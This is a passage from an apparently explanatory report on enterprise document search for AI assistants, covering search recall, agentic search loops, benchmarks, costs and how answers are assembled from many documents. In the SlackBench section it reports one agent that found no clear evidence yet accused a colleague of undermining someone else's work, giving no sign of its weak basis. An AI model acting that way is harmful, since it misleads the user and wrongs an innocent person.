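Sun and colleagues also ran both searches on subsets of 5,000 to 160,000 documents. Recall fell as the collection grew, and neighbouring documents became more similar.

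Two later studies measured the decline in more detail. Both started with 1,144 documents, including all the gold documents and a set of deliberately confusing ones, and then added background documents without changing the questions. In *SAG2* (2026), BM25's recall in the top five was 90.3% for the smallest collection, 76.1% for 42,587 documents (about the size of the invented company's collection) and 62.4% for the full set. The needed documents were always in the index, but they had to rank above more and more others to reach the top five.

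Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BM25 Wins at Scale*, scored the answers from 0 to 100. Between the smallest collection and the largest, the score for keyword search fell from 74.7 to 50.5 and the score for vector search fell from 58.1 to 29.9. Their small embedding model may account for some of the gap between the two methods. They also paraphrased about 150 questions to test whether keyword search led only because the questions and documents shared words. Keyword search still led on the smallest collection, by 63.9 to 51.8, but they did not repeat this test on collections of more than 2,254 documents.

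Other tests give conflicting results on which method gets worse faster as a collection grows. *Aethel* (2026) expanded a financial collection from 100 to 4,123 chunks, and vector search's success rate fell from 84% to 45% while BM25's fell from 80% to 70%, though the test had only 20 questions. In *As We May Search* (2026), vector search lost just 8% of its ranking score between 1,000 and 100,000 documents and stayed ahead of BM25. Whichever method a company chooses, recall will therefore probably be lower after launch than in a pilot on a few thousand documents.

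### Tests with a different winner

Vector search clearly outperforms keyword search in *EKRAG*, a 2025 benchmark from NVIDIA. Yu and colleagues had 14 people with business and finance backgrounds write its questions about a company's news and technical blogs. Vector search also does better in *RARE* (2026), which covers company filings, patents, US federal law and Wikipedia. *RARE* is by Lee and Cho, who works at Allganize, a company that sells AI software to businesses. Akarsu and colleagues used 23,088 questions about financial filings and found that hybrid search, which combines keyword and vector search, did better than either alone. *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026) tested searches with 50 questions about a scientific facility.

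The table compares recall in the top ten results. For *RARE*, this is the share of the needed facts.

| Collection | Size | Keyword | Vector | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional technology company | 511,962 documents | 68.4% | 46.0% | not tested |
| Scientific facility | 10,000-item index | 63.1% | 52.8% | 61.9% |
| Financial filings | 7,318 documents | 73.5% | 70.3% | 80.1% |
| Company filings (*RARE*) | 3,281 chunks | 59.9% | 67.7% | not tested |
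| US federal law (*RARE*) | 4,090 chunks | 49.1% | 61.2% | not tested |
| Wikipedia (*RARE*) | 3,218 chunks | 64.6% | 92.8% | not tested |
| Company news and blogs (*EKRAG*) | at most 5,000 documents | 7.4% | 83.9% | no gain |

Five of the seven rows use the same embedding model, text-embedding-3-large. It loses badly on the fictional company, loses narrowly on the financial filings and wins on all three *RARE* collections. Since the model is the same in all five rows, the reversal must come mostly from differences between the collections and questions.

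One difference is that the financial questions name the company, sector and year, which gives keyword search exact words to match. Another is how closely the documents resemble the text that embedding models learn from. Among the five rows that share an embedding model, vector search has its largest lead, 28 points, on Wikipedia, which is typical training text. On company filings, its lead is only 8 points. Collection size may matter as well, since vector search wins only on the small collections. The labels in *RARE* could also favor vector search slightly, because Cho and Lee used the same embedding model to look for other passages to count as correct.

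The keyword result in *EKRAG* is so low that the set-up was probably faulty. BM25 put the right chunk first for 0.4% of questions and in the top ten for 7.4%, while its recall in the other rows is between 49% and 74%. Yu and colleagues do not explain the low figure. A faulty set-up would also explain why they found that hybrid search added nothing, because merging a good list with a nearly useless one cannot help much. *EKRAG* is better evidence that vector search can work well on company text than that keyword search cannot. NVIDIA also makes two of the three embedding models tested, including the winner.

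The evidence favours hybrid search as a starting point, mainly because a company can't know in advance which method will suit its documents and questions. Hybrid search doesn't always improve results, however. At the scientific facility, adding vector search with a model called e5-large-v2 lowered recall from 63.1% to 61.9%, while using a newer model, bge-m3, raised it to 65.7%. On Singh and Raj's public documents, hybrid search scored 0.92 out of 1 on a ranking measure, compared with 0.91 for keyword search and 0.83 for vector search.

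Results from real internal documents are rarer. Saragadam, Sharma and Pujari (2026), in *Hybrid Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Knowledge Graph Expansion*, tested a system on documents from Vodafone Idea, the telecom company where they work. Vector search alone had a recall of 63% in the top ten results. The full system, which added keyword search and a graph of related items, reached 79%.

### Why a search misses a document

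The most familiar cause of a missed document is different wording. An employee types "price rise", but the contract says "adjustment of charges". Vector search should help, but it has trouble with text that does not resemble a sentence. Akarsu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 sort 100 questions on which hybrid search had failed. It classified 73 as problems with tables, where "net income" and "2019" may be in separate cells, and only 5 as problems with vocabulary. Vocabulary would probably matter more for employees, who phrase questions less carefully than benchmark writers do.

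Internal names also cause missed documents. If everyone calls a supplier agreement "Project Heron" but the contract contains only the supplier's legal name, keyword and vector search both have little to match. Companies interviewed for *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Industry* (2025) also reported that one abbreviation can stand for different things in different documents. A search for "PO" may return documents about product owners when the employee wants purchase orders.

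Near-duplicates can crowd out other documents. If a contract exists as six drafts and a signed version, those files can take seven of the top ten results. Cho and Lee tested questions that each depended on four separate facts, and measured how often the top ten results contained all four. With one of the best embedding models they tested, the figure was 66.4% on Wikipedia, 27.9% on patents, 8.5% on company filings and 5.0% on federal law. Recall fell as the similarity between passages rose, although they had only four collections to compare. Exact repetition did less harm, because any copy of a needed fact was enough.

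A fixed limit on results can make a complete answer impossible. If the assistant passes ten chunks to the model, the answer can cover at most ten of the twelve supplier contracts, even with a perfect ranking. It will cover fewer if several chunks come from the same contract.

Filters remove documents before the search scores them, so better ranking cannot recover a document that was filtered out by mistake. An assistant that turns "in 2027" into a filter on the file date will exclude a contract from 2021 whose terms still apply. A filter on the "Signed contracts" folder excludes every contract saved elsewhere. To imitate real filing, Sun and colleagues put 8% of their documents in the wrong place, a rate they chose rather than measured. If each of the twelve contracts had an 8% chance of being outside the folder, the filter would have a 63% chance of excluding at least one, so even a low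 rate of misfiling matters when an answer needs many documents.

### Finding all twelve contracts

The same arithmetic applies to the search itself. If it finds each of the twelve contracts with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, it finds 10.8 of them on average, a recall of 90%. But the probability of finding all twelve is 0.9¹², or 28%. At 95% per contract, the chance of a complete list is 54%, and at 99% it is 89%.

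In real searches, the chance of finding one document depends on which others are found. Contracts written from the same template tend to be found or missed together, which makes both complete lists and large gaps more likely. When a search returns only a few results, one document can displace another, so the chance of finding the complete set can fall well below the independent estimate. On company filings, Cho and Lee's search succeeded for 90.1% of the questions that needed one fact. If each fact were found independently, it would have succeeded for about 66% of the questions that needed four, but it succeeded for 8.5%. Some of that drop may occur because a question that combines four facts matches each of them less closely.

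Wang and colleagues found a similar gap on their smallest collection. BM25 returned at least one gold chunk for 94.7% of the answerable questions, but all the gold chunks for only 56.4%. A measure that counts any relevant result as a success would hide most of this problem.

### What improves recall

Akarsu and colleagues tested most of the common remedies on the same questions in April 2026. Each question has one right document, so the figures are the share of questions for which that document appeared in the top five results.

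| Search method | Recall in the top five |
|---|---|
| Vector search | 58.7% |
| Vector search with an invented answer as the query | 54.4% |
| Vector search with three extra versions of the query | 64.0% |
| Keyword search | 64.4% |
| Hybrid search | 69.5% |
| Hybrid search with a short summary added to each document | 71.7% |
| Hybrid search with reranking | 81.6% |

In query rewriting, a language model writes other versions of the question, for example replacing "price rise" with "annual indexation" or "adjustment of charges", and the assistant merges the search results. Microsoft's *Raising the bar for RAG excellence with Azure AI Search* describes a small model that writes up to ten versions. Microsoft, which sells the product, says this is especially useful for keyword indexes. In the table, three extra versions raised vector search's score by 5.3 points, but this only brought it level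 with plain keyword search.

Rewriting the query can also make results worse. The second row of the table uses HyDE, in which a model writes an imaginary answer and the assistant searches for text that resembles it. On financial questions, the invented figures pulled the search towards the wrong filings. Yu and colleagues tried HyDE with six language models and found no consistent gain. Akarsu and colleagues also tested a system that began with hybrid search and rewrote the query whenever the results looked poor. It reached 65.8%, less than hybrid search alone. All their rewriting used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, and their questions were already precise, which left less room for improvement than an employee's three-word question would.

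A glossary gives the rewriting model internal names it could not otherwise supply. *Golden-Retriever* (2024) describes a system in which a model identifies and clarifies jargon in a question before the search. The paper reports significantly more accurate answers, but the comparison covers the whole system, so the glossary's effect on recall is unclear. A company can start its glossary with terms from failed searches. Each entry should record which department uses the term, because abbreviations like "PO" can mean different things in different departments.

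Reranking gave the largest gain in the table, 12.1 points over hybrid search. The test used Cohere's Rerank 4.0 Pro, a commercial model that its maker had evaluated on financial documents, so other collections may benefit less. Reranking helps most when the first ranking is poor. In *EKRAG*, it raised recall in the top five from 65.1% to 75.7% with a weaker embedding model, but only from 74.2% to 78.2% with the best one.

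Recall also depends on how many candidates the reranker receives. Akarsu and colleagues report that it rose from 82.6% to 88.8% when the reranker received 100 candidates instead of 50. They report recall of only 45.8% with 20 candidates, which they attribute to missing documents. That explanation conflicts with their own finding that the first 20 hybrid results contained the right document for 87.7% of questions, so the exact figures from this experiment deserve some caution. *SAG2* takes the approach further by having models make more than 300 judgments per question on top of keyword search. This raised recall in the top five from 62.4% to 77.2% on the full EnterpriseRAG-Bench collection, and from 76.1% to 89.6% on 42,587 documents.

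The simplest way to miss fewer documents is to return more results. In the financial test, hybrid search had the right document in its top five for 69.5% of questions, in its top ten for 80.1% and in its top twenty for 87.7%. But the model then has more irrelevant text to read. On EnterpriseRAG-Bench, about nine of the ten documents keyword search returned were irrelevant, since most questions needed only one. Yu and colleagues found that answers improved as the number of chunks rose from one to five, but that ten were no better than five.

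That plateau applies to questions with one or a few sources. A question that asks for a list, like the one about supplier contracts, needs a limit well above the number of entries the list might contain, which is unknown beforehand. One option is to retrieve a hundred or more chunks for such questions and group them by contract before applying the limit, so that seven versions of one agreement count once.

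## Searching in steps: agents that query, read and decide when to stop

A single search is based only on the question, which may not contain the words needed to find the answer. Suppose the price clause in Contract 1207 allows prices to rise "as set out in Schedule C of master agreement MA-40". A search for "supplier price rise 2027" may find this clause, but it probably won't find Schedule C, a bare table of years and percentages in another document. Someone who has read the clause knows to search for MA-40 next. Researchers call this a multi-hop question because answering it means following a lead from one document to another.

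### The search loop

An agent can follow the lead because it can search again after reading. It consists of a language model and a harness, the software that carries out the model's searches and returns the results. Its work on Contract 1207 might go like this:

| Step | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Plan | Works out that it needs the price cap for 2027, including any amendments |
| Choose a source | Picks the contract archive over email and chat |
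| Query | Searches for "Contract 1207 price adjustment" |
| Read | Finds that the clause refers to Schedule C of MA-40 |
| Revise | Searches for "MA-40 Schedule C" and reads a cap of 4% for 2027 |
| Stop | Finds no later amendment to either document and writes the answer |

One model usually searches, reads and decides when to stop. At each turn it receives the question, its earlier requests and everything those requests returned, and it writes either another request or an answer. Unless the developer adds a stopping rule, the search ends when the model writes an answer, whether or not it has enough evidence.

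### Questions that need several searches

Choubey and colleagues built their benchmark, HERB, around questions of this kind. One question asks for the demo links that coworkers shared for competitors' products. The agent has to find the competitors' names in chat and meeting transcripts, then search again for each name. Another asks which features a team discussed but never built, so the agent has to collect the proposals from chat and check each one against the code records.

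With GPT-4o, an agent scored 32.96 out of 100 on average, while the best method that searched only once, a hybrid search, scored 20.61. These results are from 2025, and newer models would probably do better. On questions about customers, the agent scored 41.35 and the single search scored zero, a difference that accounts for more than four fifths of the agent's overall gain. On questions about the content of discussions and documents, the agent did slightly worse, at 32.22 against 34.87. The agent therefore gained mainly from looking up customers, employees and code changes in structured records, and searching the same text repeatedly seems to have helped much less.

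### Choosing where to look

The agent often failed to use those records. Choubey and colleagues inspected 50 of its runs and found that 21 relied on text search alone. On five of ten questions about links and code changes, the agent answered from passing mentions in the text and never opened the record that listed the links or changes. In four runs it used a tool incorrectly, for example by entering an employee number where the tool expected a name. It also tended to accept the first result without searching further.

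*WorkSurface-Bench* (Liang, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) measures the choice of source separately from the answer. Its 1,151 questions require documents, database tables, a record of which files feed into which others, or some combination of these. The table compares one compulsory document search with an agent that could use all three sources, and gives the range of average answer scores for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5.

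| What the question needs | One document search | Agent with all sources |
|---|---|---|
| Documents only | 80.8–82.2% | 80.8–83.1% |
| Tables only | 0.0–0.4% | 85.2–86.5% |
| File records only | 24.1–29.0% | 64.9–73.9% |
| Two or three of these | 0.0–7.6% | 38.9–70.9% |

Scores on tables were near zero because the benchmark keeps its larger tables in a database that the document search does not cover. Many companies similarly keep contracts in one system and invoices in another. For questions that need only documents, the loop barely improved scores.

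These three models almost always opened the sources they needed, but they often opened unnecessary ones too. When Liang and colleagues named the necessary sources and removed the others, the agents chose sources nearly perfectly, but the four models tested still averaged only 56.1% to 75.3% on the answers. The agents sometimes missed evidence within the right source or made mistakes when combining what they found. Removing the unnecessary tools made the runs cheaper but didn't consistently improve the answers.

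### Current agents on chat, code and documents

In November 2026, Li and colleagues reported results for 33 combinations of model and harness on the 140 tasks in SlackBench. The benchmark's collection has about 3,000 Slack messages in 15 channels, 14 code repositories and 9 Google Docs. People wrote 35% of the messages and substantially rewrote another 35%, so the chat should be more realistic than fully generated chat.

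In 58 of the 140 tasks, the agent has to find specific information. In 14 it has to write a summary, and in 20 it has to recognise a pattern of behaviour, such as one colleague taking credit for another's work. The other 48 are questions that the agent should decline or correct. The overall score is the unweighted average of the four category scores.

| Agent | Search tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|
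| Gemini 4 Argon in Antigravity | 70.7% | 80.25% |
| Muse Wonder in Muse Code | 81.0% | 73.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 67.8% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 71.8% | 72.7% |
| People using AI tools | 91% | 84.5% |

Only five of the 33 combinations scored above 66% overall. Gemini's lead comes largely from questions where the right response was to decline or to correct the question, and Meta's Muse Wonder was clearly better at finding information. For a company choosing an assistant mainly for search, the search column is therefore more useful than the overall score. The human score comes from only three researchers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 77% to 92%, which includes Gemini's overall score. The gap between people and the best agent is larger on search tasks, at ten points.

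How an agent reaches the data also affects its score. In the main test, agents used a tool server, a program that offers functions such as "search messages" and "list channel history". Li and colleagues then gave seven of them the exported Slack messages as files, which they could search and read with ordinary terminal commands. Their overall scores rose by an average of 7.85 points. With files, the agents used 59% of their calls to read and 30% to search, compared with 27% and 51% with the tool server. Each tool-server search also returned a lot of metadata, which filled the prompt.

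The gain varied by model. GPT-5.5 improved by 17 points on search tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 lost 5 points on them and gained only 1 point overall, although its costs fell by 54%. The Slack export was also small, at about 790,000 tokens. On the far larger EnterpriseRAG-Bench, an agent with terminal commands found fewer of the needed documents than a single keyword search did. Direct file access therefore looks most useful for a project folder or a few channels. For a whole company, the agent also needs a search index, and access to any exported files must follow each user's permissions.

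### Checking an answer in the wrong place

The most important search failure that Li and colleagues describe is checking an answer only near where the agent found it. The agent that missed a later meeting in another channel made this mistake. It could confirm from the messages it checked that the earlier meeting took place, but not that it was the last one.

The same problem affects any question about what is latest, current or complete. If an agent finds an amendment in a supplier's folder, reading the rest of the folder will not reveal a newer amendment saved in the legal department's archive. The agent has to check every source that could hold a later document, for example by searching them all for the contract number and sorting the results by date.

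An agent can make a sensible check and still answer wrongly if it ignores what it finds. One agent was asked whether a researcher had run an experiment on the newer or the older version of some test software. According to early messages, the newer version lacked a necessary option that an older project had. The agent loaded 40 recent messages to see whether the team had switched back. These showed that the team had added the option to the newer version and run the experiment there, but the agent still answered "older". Another search would not have helped, because the correct evidence was already in the agent's prompt.

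A third agent completed the first hop of its search but not the second. It had to identify a paper that a researcher called Marcus had mentioned, and at step 20 it found his message, "reading the EM paper rn". "EM" stood for emergent misalignment, and the full title was in another project's channel. The agent guessed at other meanings, including "EchoMimic" and "Effective Multilingual", and ran the search for "EM paper" three times. It opened the right channel twice without picking out the title. After 92 steps it stopped searching and named a different paper, whose full title appeared in the first channel.

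Agents can also answer an easier question than the one they were asked. An agent asked who contributed most to a project may count messages, although the person posting most may only be running experiments with tools that someone else built. In one run, an agent looked for a colleague who kept undermining someone else's results. After more than 120 steps it had found no clear case, but it reasoned that one must exist because the user had mentioned a concern. It then accused the wrong person, in an answer that gave the reader no sign of how weak the evidence was.

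### Searching larger archives

SlackBench's collection is small enough for an agent to read much of it. *AGORA* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 9,664 real documents containing 372 million tokens, too many for any agent to read in full. The documents are divided into eight collections for fields such as law, finance and health. Each of the 362 questions requires evidence from several files and has a single numerical answer, which a program can check.

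In June 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of eight models, answering 59.4% of questions correctly, and GPT-5.5 was second with 54.7%. On a sample of 40 questions, graduate researchers using a text editor and its search function answered 33 correctly (82.5%), compared with 24 (60.0%) for the best model.

Newer models have since replaced all the leading ones in this test. On SlackBench, GPT-5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 60.5% with the same harness, so current models would probably do better on AGORA too. AGORA's questions are also harder than most that employees ask. Guo and colleagues removed every question that three models all answered correctly, and replaced names with indirect descriptions so that one or two keyword searches would not find the evidence, whereas an employee who knows a contract number will search for it directly.

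The kinds of failure are likely to last longer than the scores. Guo and colleagues sorted the errors into five categories:

- The agent never opened a document it needed.
- It opened the right document but took the wrong value from it.
- It ignored a requirement in the question.
- It ran out of time, turns or room in its prompt.
- It invented an answer or forgot something it had found earlier.

The first three kinds accounted for most errors in nearly all the models. GPT-5.5 was an exception. Its most common problem was running out of time, turns or room, which affected 24.6% of all questions, compared with at most 1.1% for the two DeepSeek models. Invention affected fewer than 12% of questions for the five stronger models, but about 40% for the small ones.

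In the main test, each agent searched only the collection for the question's own field. The researchers also merged all eight collections for a subset of 104 questions. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 54.8% to 38.5% when all the files were in one folder, but was 56.7% when each field had its own folder, so searching the larger archive did not lower its accuracy when the files were grouped by field. The folders helped DeepSeek-V4-Pro less. Its accuracy fell from 46.2% to 40.4% with them and to 37.5% without them. A company that merges its sources into one index should keep the folder and source names visible to the agent.

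The harness made a similar difference. On the same 104 questions, GPT-5.5 scored 54.8% with a minimal harness and 68.3% with the open-source harness OpenHands. A buyer should therefore test the complete assistant, since the model alone is a poor guide to how well it will search.

### Training a model to search

Most agents use a general-purpose model with instructions for searching. *KARL*, published in March 2026, describes how Databricks trained an open model, GLM 4.5 Air, specifically for this work. The company used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

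The model explores a collection and writes practice questions, with reference answers based on the documents it finds. It then attempts each question eight times, and an automatic grader compares its answers with the reference answer. The team discards questions that the model always or never answers correctly, and another model removes ambiguous questions and those with faulty reference answers. The first model trains on the remaining attempts, then repeats the process with new questions.

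For each attempt, training tries to bring the two sides of this equation together:

β × ln(new probability / old probability) = r − V

Here r is the reward for the attempt, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one in the simplest case. The constant β limits how far the model moves from its previous version. V is a benchmark for the question, which the team calculates from all the attempts:

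V = β × ln(average of exp(r / β))

If two of the eight attempts are correct and β is 1, V is 0.36. For a correct attempt, r − V is 0.64, so the goal of training is to make it about 1.9 times as likely. For a wrong attempt, r − V is −0.36, so the goal is to make it about 0.7 times as likely. If all eight attempts get the same reward, r − V is zero and there is nothing to learn, so the team discards such questions. The actual method uses two different values of β, but the principle is the same.

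When the record of searches becomes too long, at 150,000 characters on the hardest task, the model has to replace it with a short summary and continue from that. The reward covers the whole attempt, so training also rewards summaries that lead to correct answers. On web questions that require finding one person or thing from many clues, a version of KARL scored 57.0% with these summaries and 38.9% without them. When the trained model wrote the summaries for the untrained one, the untrained model's score rose from 44% to 54%.

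KARL can also make several attempts at a question in parallel. The model then receives only the final answers, not the full search records, and combines those answers into one, searching again if necessary. If the question asks for a list of contracts, one attempt may find some that another missed.

Databricks tested this on 57 questions about 3,395 of its own internal notes, such as product managers' meeting notes. A typical question was which customers raised concerns about a product and what those concerns were. The score measures how many of the expected facts, an average of 10.5 per question, appear in the answer.

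| Model | Score on company notes |
|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 Air, before training | 33.4 |
| KARL, one attempt | 35.7 |
| KARL, three attempts | 44.8 |
| KARL, ten attempts | 47.8 |
| KARL, twenty attempts | 49.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46.1 |

Training alone added only 2.3 points here. The team had trained KARL on biomedical abstracts and web pages, so the notes tested how well its skills transferred to unfamiliar material. Repeated attempts added 13.3 points, and they also help models without special training. With twenty attempts each, KARL led the untrained model by 1.9 to 5.9 points across the paper's six benchmarks. A company can therefore get much of the benefit by running an ordinary agent several times and merging the answers. Even the best result covered only about half the expected facts, though the other models compared are now several versions old.

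### Deciding when to stop

*HALT* (2026) points out that an agent that stops early can miss a hop, while searching further costs money and can bring in distracting evidence. It also notes that even agents trained by reinforcement learning often search too much or too little.

*KARL* shows both problems. Before training, the model made an average of 134 more searches after retrieving every document it needed, on web questions that it still answered wrongly. After two rounds of training, the average was 57. Its accuracy on the questions in this comparison rose from 53% to 71%. But *KARL* also reports that the trained model gave up early more often. In one case it stopped after 13 queries without an answer, although it had found the sports statistics it needed and only the arithmetic was left. The team suspects that the model learned to associate short searches with success.

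In AGORA, most correct answers came after a low or moderate number of turns, and most runs that used much of the 200-turn limit were wrong. Guo and colleagues conclude that an agent that fails early rarely recovers by searching longer. However, harder questions also take longer, so the error may come from the difficulty of the question and not the length of the search. Stopping such a search early would save money but wouldn't by itself produce a correct answer.

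The right limit also depends on the model and the task. In correct AGORA runs, GPT-5.5 made a median of 12 tool calls and Gemini 3.1 Pro made 34, so a limit of 20 would have cut off more than half of Gemini's correct runs. On KARL's web questions, raising the limit from 10 steps to 200 steadily improved the results, but raising it further to 400 did not. A company can set its own limit by plotting accuracy against the number of steps on a set of test questions.

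Asking an agent to judge its own progress is not enough to make it stop searching. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that agents kept querying a source after judging that it returned nothing useful, even when they could see a running count of those judgments. The harness therefore has to enforce the stop. *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a rule that scores the usefulness of each search result and tells the agent to stop after a set number of consecutive low scores. The rule can also make the agent continue if it tries to finish while more evidence would help.

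For the supplier question, the rule could end the search after four consecutive queries that return no new contract. The queries would have to differ in wording and source, because four versions of "price rise" will all miss a contract that says "indexation".

A firm budget can stop an agent that doesn't stop searching on its own. The test system in *Quantifying the Accuracy and Cost Impact of Design Decisions* (2026) shows the agent how many searches and tokens it has left, and blocks any request beyond the limit. Showing the remaining budget lets the model plan its last searches. If the limit ends the search, the assistant should tell the user, since a list from an interrupted search is more likely to have gaps.

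### Time and cost

Most of the wait comes from the language model, not the search. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (2026) timed a fixed pipeline that rewrote the query, searched once, reranked the results and answered. Retrieval took at most 5% of the time and reranking at most 2%, while rewriting the query and writing the answer took nearly all the rest. An agent that takes ten turns calls the model ten times, so a faster index will hardly shorten the wait.

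The number of tokens the model reads can grow faster than the number of searches, because the model rereads its history at every turn. If each search returns 5,000 tokens, the model has read 5,000 after one search and 5,000 + 10,000 + … + 50,000, or 275,000, after ten. Many providers charge less for text that the model has already processed, which reduces the bill but not the number of tokens. Compressing the history and returning shorter search results can reduce both.

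*AgenticRAG* (2026) measured how many more tokens an agent for company knowledge bases uses than a single search. On BRIGHT, a public retrieval benchmark, the agent used 52,300 tokens per question, 2.6 times as many as a single search. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, recall in the top result rose from 8.4% to 49.6%. On long financial filings, the agent used 114,800 tokens, 7.8 times as many, and answered 92% of the questions correctly. The model scored 94% when it received the right evidence directly, so better search could have improved the score only slightly. Letting the agent send several queries at once reduced its tool calls from 6.79 to 4.79 per question, with similar recall.

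One run of SlackBench's 140 tasks cost from under $1 to over $500, depending on the agent. Muse Wonder cost $143 in Muse Code, or about $1 per task, but more than $500 in Claude Code, where it scored 3 points lower. More reasoning at each step can be worth paying for. Claude Opus 4.7's score rose from 48.8% at its lowest reasoning setting to 67.6% at its highest.

Running several attempts at once multiplies the cost but adds less to the waiting time. With ten attempts, KARL matched Claude Opus 4.6 on average across its six benchmarks, at about 33% lower cost and 47% lower latency. A single KARL attempt cost less than 10 cents. Databricks reported these figures for its own model.

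### When one search is the better choice

An employee who wants the travel policy needs one document and shouldn't have to wait for an agent to explore three systems. In *WorkSurface-Bench*, a single search was about as good as a full agent on questions that only needed documents. With the weakest model, GPT-4o-mini, the single search scored 70.0% and the agent 19.7%. A company that uses a small model to save money may therefore lose accuracy by giving it more freedom to search.

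An assistant can run one hybrid search for every question and start an agent only when there is a reason to. Some reasons are clear from the question, such as a request for a total, a complete list or the latest version. Others appear only in the search results, such as a price clause that refers to a schedule in another agreement. The model can check for such references before it answers, which takes one extra call but avoids running the full agent loop for simple questions, such as one about the travel policy.

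## Combining documents: lists, totals, conflicts and unstated relations

The answer can be wrong even when the search has worked and the model's prompt contains all twelve supplier contracts with their amendments. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) uses the term "composition failure" for cases where the retrieved text contains the right fact, but the answer names the wrong item, merges two competing items or gives only a vague paraphrase.

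The model's task depends on the question. It has to compile a list to answer "Which contracts allow a price rise in 2027?" and calculate a total to answer "How much could the rises cost us?" If a contract and its amendment give different caps on price rises, the model has to reconcile them. If someone asks which projects a price rise would affect, the model may have to infer a link between contracts and projects that no document states. These tasks go wrong in different ways, so a general instruction to answer from the documents is not enough.

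### Listing every case

A model can leave items out of a list even when its prompt contains them all. *DeepSynth-Eval* (2026) gave models the source material for survey articles and graded the results against a checklist. The low-scoring models wrote short, general accounts that omitted many of the items. When the task specified categories or attributes to cover, they omitted some of those too, and they more often added claims and comparisons that the sources did not support.

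Extracting the facts before writing the list is safer. The assistant gives the model one document at a time, asks it to fill in a row of a table, and then writes the list from the rows.

| Contract | Source | Cap for 2027 | Words in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1182 | Original contract | 5% | "no more than 5%" |
| 1182 | Amendment 2, clause 7 | 3% | "no more than 3%" |
| 1207 | Price clause | See MA-40 | "as set out in Schedule C" |
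| 1207 | Master agreement MA-40, Schedule C | 4% | "2027: 4%" |
| 1215 | Whole contract | Not stated | None |

Each row has only one source. If Contract 1182 had a single row, the model would have to choose between 5% and 3% while extracting, and nobody reading the table would know it had chosen. Separate rows also help prevent what *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) calls document linking failure, in which a system cannot reliably connect a result to its source document.

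The table also makes omissions easy to count. For twelve contracts, it should have at least one row each, and a simple program can check this. The table needs to allow "not stated" as an entry because a model that has to put a number in every cell may invent one.

Extraction requires one model call per document, although the calls can run at the same time. If employees often ask about the same few terms, the company can build the table once and update it whenever a contract changes.

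*Benchmark for Structured Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Perovskite Photovoltaics* (2026) compared passage search with querying a table of data from papers about perovskite solar cells. Passage search answered none of the list, count or maximum questions correctly. When a model with 14 billion parameters could also query the table, it correctly answered 60% of the list questions about papers from 2013 to 2021 and 44% of those about later papers. Passage search probably did worse largely because a handful of passages cannot represent every paper. Even with the table, about half the lists were wrong, so the answers still need checking.

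### Computing a total

*Structured RAG for Answering Aggregative Questions* (2025) gives the example of finding the youngest candidate in a collection of CVs. One missing CV can change the answer without any sign of the error. Totals have the same weakness, because omitting a contract has the same effect as counting its value as zero.

The arithmetic is easy to get right, since the model can pass it to a database query or a short program. Deciding which amounts belong in the sum is harder. Tambi and colleagues asked how the money appropriated for the US State Department's Foreign Intercourse accounts changed from fiscal 1923 to fiscal 1924. The question excluded some kinds of appropriation and counted two-year appropriations in the year they began. The correct answer was a fall of $26,840.92, which the agents found in 15 of 30 attempts. In seven others they reported a rise of $63,159.08,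 because their total for 1923 was $90,000, or about 1%, too low.

*NumTrace* (2026), which traces the figures in financial agents' answers to their inputs, describes a case of correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs. An agent was asked how the values of Jefferies Financial Group's three largest holdings had changed over a quarter, with a holding defined as the sum of all rows for one security. The agent instead took a single row for Alphabet shares from each of two filings and reported a rise of $243.54 million. The two rows also covered different combinations of investment managers, so they did not represent the same part of the holding.

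The instructions that *ScalableRAG* (2026) gives its model suggest a procedure that would catch many of these errors:

1. Narrow the collection to exactly the documents the question covers.
2. Read a few of them to learn how they write the value.
3. Extract the value from every document.
4. Check that the number of extracted values is what it should be.
5. Have software calculate the total, average or maximum.

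If a document can contain several values, as an invoice can, step 3 has to extract all of them. *ScalableRAG* provides a separate tool for this because its standard tool returns only one value per document.

The first step in compiling a list or total should not depend on a relevance ranking. *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* (2026) analyses the question "How many papers apply to the legal domain?" An ordinary search missed a relevant passage because its wording differed too much from the question's. Giving the system longer to reason did not help, because it stopped after finding only part of the evidence. The paper's method filters for words such as "legal" and "law", then loosens or tightens the filter. On this question, it found every relevant paper.

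Software also has to convert values to the same unit before adding them. Suppose the company spends €200,000 a year under Contract 1182. A 3% rise would cost at most €6,000. Another supplier's schedule allows a rise of €3 per 100 units, so it could charge €1,800 more on an order of 60,000 units. Software can add €6,000 and €1,800, but not 3% and €3 per 100 units.

The software must support the calculation the question requires. In the solar-cell study, questions about trends needed medians, but the database had no median function. The model used the average instead, which a few extreme values can distort. It got 5–6% of these questions right, compared with 13% when it had no documents. An answer that gives a calculated figure should therefore show the formula and the number of documents used, so that the employee can notice if the software used an average instead of a median, or included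 nine contracts instead of twelve.

### Using a similar but wrong document

A prompt that contains the right document may also contain others that look almost the same. *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval* (Sugue, 2026) reports that the AI company Seekr measured the effect by asking two models 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements. Each model answered first with only the correct statement in its prompt, then with statements from other years added, and finally with whatever a search of all the statements returned.

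| What the model received | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the correct statement | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| The correct statement and similar ones from other years | 85.0% | 87.5% |
| Results of searching all statements (answered questions only) | 37.1% | 30.4% |

From the first row to the second, Llama's score fell by eight questions and Qwen's by four, so the test gives only a rough estimate of the effect. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at keeping the years apart. The last row is not directly comparable because it leaves out questions the models did not answer. Even so, most of the loss in the full system came from searches that selected the wrong statement. For a company with many similar records, improving the search would probably help more than changing the model.

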